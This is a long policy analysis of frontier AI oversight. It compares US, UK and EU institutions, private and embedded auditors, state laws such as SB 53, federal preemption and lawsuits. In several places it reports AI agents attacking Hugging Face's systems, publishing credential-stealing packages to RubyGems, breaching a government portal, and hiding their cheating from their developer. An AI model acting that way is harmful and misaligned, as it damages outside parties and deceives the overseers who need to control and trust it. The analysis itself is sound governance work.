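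The institute cannot demand access to a model or block its release. Developers cooperate because the testing is useful to them and refusing would look bad. This voluntary cooperation has been enough for the institute to find problems that developers had missed, including Mythos 5's conduct in the institute's hacking exercise. Nobody knows whether a developer would follow the institute's advice against a release worth billions of dollars.

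Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has had the legal power to demand information from AI developers, evaluate, restrict, or recall their models, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them fund research or promote the use of AI, so a much smaller number supervise frontier models.

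| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Perhaps 40 at most, judging by the budget | Over 100 technical staff | Over 125, across all its work |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million | – |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can compel it |
| Can block a model | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

Europe's experience with incident reports shows that a regulator's power is of little use if the law poorly defines what it covers. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

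The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* attributes the gap to the law's definition of "serious incidents", which companies must report. Its drafters wrote the definition for finished AI products before they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers death, serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An attack on a software company fits none of these well, because "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind courts. It is also unclear whether the law covers a model that a company uses only internally, and such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. That incident probably had to be reported only because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part and was on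 public sale by the time the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.

An American agency would have the same trouble with a bad definition, and after *Loper Bright* it could not count on a court to accept its guidelines. Congress would do better to list events that anyone can observe, such as an AI agent getting past its developer's controls, and let the regulator add to the list.

### Whether existing laws are enough

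Some people doubt that any of this requires a new law. Fraud, hacking, negligence and unfair business practices are already illegal, whether or not the offender uses AI. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software, bank supervisors oversee lending models, and the FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers. These agencies know their own fields, and a doctor's diagnostic tool and a bank's credit model don't obviously need the same regulator. Trump's June order takes this approach to crime by directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

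The argument is strong for most uses of AI but weaker for frontier models, because nearly all of these laws apply after somebody has suffered harm, and none gives an agency a general right to examine a model before release. The hacking laws also depend on a person's intent, and a prosecutor would have trouble finding anyone who intended OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A civil suit like California's can avoid that difficulty, but it cannot prevent the attack.

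The Commerce Department's directive is the best test of the argument because it applied an existing law to a frontier model. The law was strong enough to remove the product, but it had no standard for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous and gave the company no hearing.

### The case against a permanent agency

Others accept that the law has gaps but oppose filling them with a new agency. Agencies tend to outlast the reasons for creating them, and they can end up protecting the companies they regulate. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes from 1938, let no new company join the major airlines in forty years. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

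A frontier regulator could become too cautious, even though it would have no power over prices and a law could exempt small companies. Officials will face hearings if they approve a model that then does damage, but will hear mostly from the developer if they delay a useful one. Requiring written reasons and making every stop order expire would discourage excessive caution, because officials would have to keep justifying the delay.

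Since *Slaughter*, opponents can also argue that an AI agency would give every new president a way to punish an AI company. Just Security notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic in June because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. There is no public proof of that, but the secrecy of the directive makes it hard to rule out. However, the president already had this power without an AI agency, and a statute such as the FRONTIER Act could limit it.

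The usual alternative to a large agency is private assessors, but the market for their services is still undeveloped. ARI therefore argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government has to do the assessments itself at first and can hand them over gradually, while keeping the power to act when a private assessor fails.

Congress would also have to decide where to put the agency. The Commerce Department both promotes American technology and tests it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, and Congress broke it up in 1974 partly because people no longer trusted it to regulate an industry it was promoting. A separate AI agency would avoid this conflict but would have to build a technical staff from nothing, and CAISI's few specialists would be the obvious people to recruit.

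Congress could make the testing center permanent, since its staff take years to assemble and its testing involves no coercion, and put an expiry date only on the power to stop models. If Congress failed to renew that power, the United States would have roughly the British arrangement, in which skilled testers can warn about a model but not prevent its release.

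## Whether outside auditors can be independent

A regulator with too few testers can rely on private ones. The FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's blueprint and the White House accord all call for outside assessors. The argument for them is that they can hire specialists faster than a government agency can and have less to gain from a favorable result than the developer does. Both claims are partly true, but hiring the best specialists can make assessors less independent, because many of those specialists have worked for the companies they would assess.

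### Four kinds of outside assessor

People use "auditor" for several jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or a company, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit can involve both, and it compares the findings with a standard.

- An evaluator tests a model, for example by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. The results show what the model did under test, but not whether the company is well run.
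- An auditor checks a company against a standard, which may be the company's own safety framework.
- A licensed verification organization, as in the FRONTIER Act, judges whether the framework itself is good enough. The government can take away its license.
- An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. The name describes the access and not the task, so any of the other three could also be embedded.

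### Hiring faster than government

Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of models. King expects the FRONTIER Act's licenses to attract engineers who have left the big AI companies, along with people from the insurance industry and government AI institutes. Private assessors can also pay more, because the federal salary cap does not apply to them.

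In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. The two groups together had fewer staff than Britain's AI Security Institute, so CAISI's small size reflects its budget more than any general limit on government. Private groups might grow quickly if a law made developers hire them, but nobody has tested that yet.

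### Conflicts of interest

An outside assessor does not earn money from selling the model, so it has less reason than the developer to want a good result. But it usually needs the developer's permission to see anything important, and it may need the developer's money too, so it risks losing both if it publishes a harsh report.

An auditor's staff can also have conflicts of interest. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the developers, and shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. A complete ban might leave too few qualified people to do the audits.

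The small number of potential clients makes independence harder still. In other industries, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. There are about five frontier developers, so an auditor whose only clients were those five, all paying equal fees, would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%, so it would have to find other work or accept a looser limit.

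### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system in which private firms would do much of the regulating. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical methods to regulate AI, while the industry bodies that write technical standards have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. Their system would work in five steps:

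1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every company the law covers must hire one of them, but it can choose which one and can switch later.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and checks that they comply.
5. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator that falls short.

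Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They should not be able to compete by being lenient, because each would lose its license if it failed to achieve the outcome the government set.

Hadfield and Clark apply this approach to the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that attackers could not use the model to produce certain toxins. At first the experts would decide case by case what counted as high confidence, but over time they could replace their judgment with specific measurements.

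The system works best when failures are common enough to compare across regulators. Car accidents happen every day, so a government would soon notice if one regulator's clients had more of them. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the clients of a lax regulator have a 2% chance of causing one each year, and those of a strict regulator have a 0.2% chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires technical staff it was already short of. Hadfield and Clark accept that it would need more technical staff.

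They also say that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. They claim one advantage is that the government could watch five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. But there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might have as many regulators to watch as companies. The idea therefore suits frontier models less well than AI products made by many firms.

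### Ball's voluntary version

Hadfield and Clark would make companies hire a regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would give them a reason to do so voluntarily. A government commission would license private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its model. If a customer used the model to commit fraud, the victim could sue the customer but not the developer.

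A developer would lose this protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behavior. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have covered OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could end the protection above some amount of damage, such as $500 million, or instead have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise.

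Ball compares frontier AI with the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards, one case at a time. One weakness in the telephone comparison is that a model, unlike a phone company, may help write the fraudster's script, and its developer can train it to refuse.

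Under this plan, the auditor would partly replace the courts as a check on developers. If the auditor were lax, neither the auditor nor the courts would protect a victim of misuse. ARI, by contrast, would not let any examination give a developer immunity.

### The race to the bottom

Both plans let companies choose who regulates them, and a company may prefer whoever asks the fewest questions. King argues that no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer could still want one that is easy to satisfy. King relies on the threat of losing a license to keep verifiers rigorous.

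Ball makes that threat stronger. If the commission revoked a private body's license, every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. Suppose developers A and B both choose a lenient body, and B's model then causes serious harm. The commission could revoke the body's license, and A would lose its protection because of B's accident. This gives A a reason to avoid the lenient body.

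However, a punishment this broad is hard to use. A commission might hesitate to strip half the industry of its protection because of one company's failure. Prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when they settled with the audit firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it. The collapse of Arthur Andersen had left four large audit firms, and an indictment might have left three. The threat also does nothing about a lenient body whose clients have avoided failure so far only by luck.

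Brundage and colleagues propose adding a nonprofit body to inspect the auditors and revoke their credentials if necessary. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. That board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who follow procedures but pay too little attention to detail, so inspection helps but does not remove the problem.

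### What happened when someone else paid the auditor

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required them to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. The rules already had safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

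The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, which for most plants was less than it cost the auditor to make three visits and to take and analyze samples, so some auditors were presumably making up their figures. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when 59% actually did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

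Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit and randomly put half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
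- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest people.

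Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest audits therefore worked partly because a regulator with the power to punish violations read them. The White House accord does not require anyone outside the company with such power to read the audit results.

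The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also depended on a measurement that a second inspector could repeat. A second auditor could similarly check some claims about frontier AI, such as whether a safeguard blocks a list of dangerous requests or whether a company's monitoring covers all its agents. But nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model has a hidden flaw, so two auditors could agree on the answer and both be wrong.

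Evidence from finance supports this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage investments paid the agencies that rated them, and those agencies were protected from liability for their errors and faced no formal government oversight.

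### Boeing's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorized employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. Under rules it adopted in 2005, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that supervised the company had about 45 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software that played a part in both crashes.

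Hadfield and Clark describe the FAA's oversight as "grossly underfunded" and note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported problems before the crashes. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more say over who could do these checks and set penalties for managers who interfered with them.

Boeing is an imperfect comparison for METR or a licensed verifier, because Boeing employed its own checkers. They were more like the internal team that the White House accord asks each company to set up. But even with outside auditors, a government that delegates the checking still needs enough experts of its own to notice when the checks are wrong.

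### The electricity grid

The American electricity industry writes many of its own rules. A large blackout in 2003 led Congress to make reliability standards compulsory two years later. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, drafts and enforces the standards, and a federal commission approves them and can ask for new ones. The policy analyst Christopher Covino proposed a similar system for AI in a 2024 opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank. He thought it could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and might win support from Republicans who would oppose a conventional regulator.

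AI auditors could immediately use one feature of the grid model, its funding. The grid inspector gets most of its money from charges that electricity users ultimately pay, under a budget that the federal commission approves, so a utility cannot cut the inspector's income by taking its business elsewhere.

But the grid's system can be slow. After a 2011 freeze in Texas knocked out power plants, federal staff and the industry body recommended protecting them from the cold. A mandatory standard took effect only in 2023, two years after another winter storm left millions without power and killed more than 200 people. Covino himself points out that the system took decades to develop. Utilities also share an interest in reliability, because one company's failure can black out its neighbors, and many do not compete for customers. Frontier developers compete directly, and a rule that delays one may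 help another.

### What outside assessors could see at the start of 2026

Most assessors of frontier models had the same access as any customer. They could send a model questions and study the answers, but could not see how it was trained, how it reached an answer or what the company's own tests had found. The few groups that saw a model before release rarely had it for more than a few weeks. Developers sometimes changed the model during the tests, which made earlier results useless.

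Outside auditors got their money from philanthropy and from the developers themselves. Their contracts were usually confidential, and developers could influence what an auditor examined and published. Some developers mentioned outside testing without naming the testers, so nobody else could ask the testers about their methods.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance to show how far readers can trust an audit. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The researchers believed that no one had got past the lowest level and that the two highest were not yet feasible. They wanted the leading developers to reach the second level soon. Several of the researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more demand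 for audits, though they are frank about how weak current practice is.

Their evidence also complicates the case for private auditors. Their examples of outside tests that found problems before a model's release come from CAISI and the British institute, which are both government bodies.

### The first embedded evaluators

The summer's incidents strengthened the case for placing outside auditors inside the companies. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was itself preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

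On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. It was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment and office space. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026).

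METR will publish its risk assessments, and Akinai reports that Anthropic cannot veto them. This is an improvement, because Anthropic could have blocked METR's earlier review of the company's risk report. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Some redactions are necessary, because a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. Redactions can also remove the information readers most need, as happened with METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

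On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise, and no law required it to keep that promise.

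The same few organizations now assess both companies. This helps the assessors compare practices, but a blind spot at METR could affect the reviews of two leading developers at once.

Access does not guarantee a useful result, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Six people cannot read all of Anthropic's test records, so evaluators have to decide what to look for. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research suggests that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or disprove. It also warns that the arrangement may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

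Working closely with a company can also make an evaluator less critical of it. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. METR's staff now work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Regularly rotating evaluators would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

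### ARI's case for starting with the government

Some proposals would rely on private auditors from the beginning. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose requiring a federal license for every frontier model, based on an audit by an approved independent body. A completed audit would count as approved after a set time, so a government office with too few reviewers might approve audits it had never read.

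ARI would have the government do the assessments at first, and it is not sure that a healthy market of private verifiers will ever emerge. Under its plan, private verifiers could eventually help assess whether a developer follows its safety framework, but the government would always judge whether the framework meets federal standards.

The first question would pass to private verifiers in three phases, separately for each type of risk:

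1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. The government and a private verifier chosen by the developer both examine the company.
3. Two private verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

Government examiners would still do some of the work in every phase, so that they could repeat a verifier's tests and recognize poor testing. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, rotate the teams, and investigate when two examinations of the same company differed markedly. Verifiers might have some protection from lawsuits while the government was checking the same things, but would lose it once the public depended mainly on them.

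These safeguards resemble the ones in Gujarat, although ARI would let developers keep one verifier of their own choosing. The plan's main difficulty is its first phase, which needs many more government examiners than CAISI has.

The Indian experiment suggests a cheaper way to begin. The regulator did not need to conduct the audits itself, as long as someone other than the plants assigned the auditors, paid them and repeated some of their work. If five developers each had two assessments a year, repeating one in five would mean two repeats a year, which even a small government team might manage.

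## State legislatures, courts and federal preemption

No federal law requires an outside audit of a frontier developer. The only American statutes written for these companies come from three states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first duties under Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). States can also sue developers under older laws. The main federal proposals would override at least part of the three states' statutes.

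### Three laws from one template

California acted first with SB 53, a modest law. A State Assembly analysis called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. New York and Illinois then copied most of SB 53.

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but their main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including risk thresholds and the security of model weights. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

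| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
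| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The original version of New York's law allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version cut the maximum fines by 90% and dropped the prohibition, so none of the three laws now limits how dangerous a released model may be.

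The fines apply only to large frontier developers and are small for companies of that size. Birch, the hypothetical company that spent $12 billion and sold nothing, would have to report incidents in all three states but would face no fine under these laws for failing to do so.

### Companies that write their own rules

Under these laws, a developer mostly chooses its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them. This works if developers choose strict rules and someone notices when they break them. But fining developers for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to commit to less or to word the rules vaguely.

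An early dispute over SB 53 concerned vague wording in OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for hacking, and the group said it lacked safeguards that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, so a court would have had to decide what the framework meant.

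Companies can also change the rules in their own frameworks. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives a developer 30 days to publish a revised framework and the reasons for the revision. A developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and tell the public a few weeks later.

Illinois deals with part of this problem through audits, which Cooley (2026) sees as a shift from making companies document their procedures to making them show that the procedures work. Under SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the company complied, but not whether its framework is any good.

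### What counts as an incident

The different reporting deadlines matter less than the definition of a "critical safety incident" that all three laws share. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition.

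This helps explain why California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating. But the deception must "materially" increase catastrophic risk, and a company can easily argue that the deception did not. When California sued in November, it used its general law on unfair business practices.

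California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due on January 1, 2027. It may contain very little, but that would not be evidence that little went wrong.

The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it requires developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no injury has occurred. Replacing the state laws with the federal bill would therefore strengthen incident reporting but weaken oversight in other ways.

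### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid act of Congress overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Both are called preemption. Some federal laws set a floor that states may exceed, such as the minimum wage. The federal law on medical devices is closer to a ceiling because it stops states from adding their own safety requirements. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that it also blocks many lawsuits by injured patients over devices that regulators had approved.

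The president cannot preempt state law on his own. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. IAPP explains that it relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband money. To defeat a state law, the department would have to convince a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. The department could argue instead that a state is regulating business outside its borders, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law that affected pig farms in other states. The order did not deter New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that December, or Illinois, which acted the following summer.

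In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a broad ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An explanatory document from Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized" and state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling.

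The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on three subjects: transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that deploy AI and set conditions for their own purchases. The Act also appears to allow a requirement like the one in the vetoed SB 1047, that developers be able to shut down their models fully. The June draft would have blocked such a requirement because it concerns development.

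It is less clear whether the bill would override state protections for whistleblowers. Protecting employees from dismissal is not one of the three subjects, so the protections in California and Illinois might survive. But the sponsors' summary lists both states' laws among those the bill would override, and the bill has no whistleblower protections of its own. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that preserves the state protections.

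### If a court strikes down half the law

The FRONTIER Act replaces state duties with federal ones, but nothing in it makes the ban on state duties depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal duties, the ban could survive, and developers would then be subject to neither set of duties.

Courts decide such cases under the doctrine of severability. When part of a federal statute is invalid, judges ask whether the rest can operate without it and whether Congress would have wanted it to. They usually try to save the rest. Many statutes, including SB 53, contain a clause to that effect, but here one would make the problem worse by helping to keep the preemption in force after a court blocked the federal duties. Congress would instead need a clause ending the preemption if that happened.

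A developer could plausibly challenge the duties as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech and other disputed content. An AI company might object in the same way to having to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. The First Amendment also binds states, so a ruling on that ground would probably invalidate similar state laws. The missing clause would matter most if the federal duties failed for a reason that applies only to federal law, for example because Congress had delegated too much power to the Under Secretary.

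The bargain could also fail without any court ruling. The bill appropriates no money for the new office, and an Under Secretary could issue very weak minimum requirements. Federal duties with little practical effect would then replace the state ones. Congress could guard against this by delaying preemption until the office has issued its rules and licensed its first verifier.

### The argument for one national rule

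Supporters of a single national rule point out that the risks cross state lines. A cyberattack by a model trained in California can shut down a hospital in Ohio, whose voters have no say over California's law. This is a good reason to set a national minimum, but not to prevent states from adding to it.

A second reason is cost, since companies may have to follow fifty rulebooks. Lawyers disagree about how much the existing ones differ. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law "another unique state standard". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law follows the same structural template. A developer can write one framework and follow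 one reporting schedule for all three states. It would report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, as all three laws require, and other incidents within 72 hours. That costs very little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The state laws also reduce duplication by letting California and New York accept a federal incident-reporting system at least as strict as their own, though the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still requires a copy of each report. Congress could therefore create a single reporting system without preempting state laws.

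The cost argument may become stronger. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If another ten states passed laws with different definitions, smaller developers would find it hard to comply with them all.

Supporters also point out, correctly, that states lack classified information, such as the National Security Agency's measurements. This would seriously handicap a state that wanted to test a model's hacking ability or decide whether it was too dangerous to release. But current laws don't require states to do either, and a state doesn't need a security clearance to check whether a company has published its framework or filed a report on time.

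### The argument for the states

Defenders of state power can argue that the states acted while Congress did not. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states without a federal framework in place. The state laws are weak, but without them developers could stop publishing their own frameworks at any time.

Frontier AI is a poor fit for another common argument, which Justice Louis Brandeis made famous in 1932, that a state can try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. These laws apply to any developer whose models are available in the state, as Crowell & Moring note, and developers generally sell the same model everywhere. If Illinois's audits make models safer, those models will be safer in Texas too, so comparing the two states won't show whether the audits worked. States can still learn whether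 a rule is practical. By 2029, Illinois should know whether enough qualified auditors exist and what they charge.

States can also serve as a fallback when federal oversight is weak. This is the best argument for giving them a role, because the president can dismiss the head of a federal AI regulator but not a state attorney general. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, most of the official pressure on the company came from the states. States are a less useful fallback for dangers that only classified testing would reveal.

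OpenAI and Anthropic both accept some preemption. Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism", the states would lose some coverage, because federal incident reports would leave out models in internal use, which the state laws cover. Anthropic's "surgical" preemption would displace state law only on the safety functions that a sufficiently strong federal law covers. That is better for the public, but someone has to decide whether a long federal bill that is stronger on some points and weaker on others is strong enough overall.

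### Suing after the harm

Courts can impose consequences without waiting for a new regulator. Judges are independent of the companies and can order a developer to hand over internal records it would not otherwise publish.

Tort law lets people recover money for harm that someone else wrongfully caused. To win a negligence case against an AI developer, a victim must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. A victim may also sue under product liability law by arguing that the model was defective, but courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

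Causation is easiest to prove when the developer's own agent does the damage, as at Hugging Face, and harder to prove when a criminal uses the model. A widow suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI can argue that the gunman's choice was the real cause. The company has also raised a free speech defense, which she disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

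State frontier laws may help such plaintiffs a little. The New York and Illinois laws do not let private citizens sue over violations, but they do not affect other legal rights. A jury can often treat a company's failure to follow its own published precautions as evidence of carelessness, which gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1.4 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would cost far less than the expected harm it prevented, but more than twice what it saved shareholders. A catastrophe might also leave no working courts to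 hear claims.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When a small accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that could have happened. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. This requires a small accident to happen first and a court willing to estimate how large the disaster could have been.

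### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida has asked a court to act before a catastrophe. In June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in state court. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the claims included product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and focused on harm to children. The case moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

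On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that he wanted the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. The motion cited the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites and a breach of an Australian health department site, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). It also cited a report by Walker and Lotz's outlet that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior. Most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

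OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The reply serves OpenAI's interests, but the point is fair, because an order against one developer would not bind its rivals.

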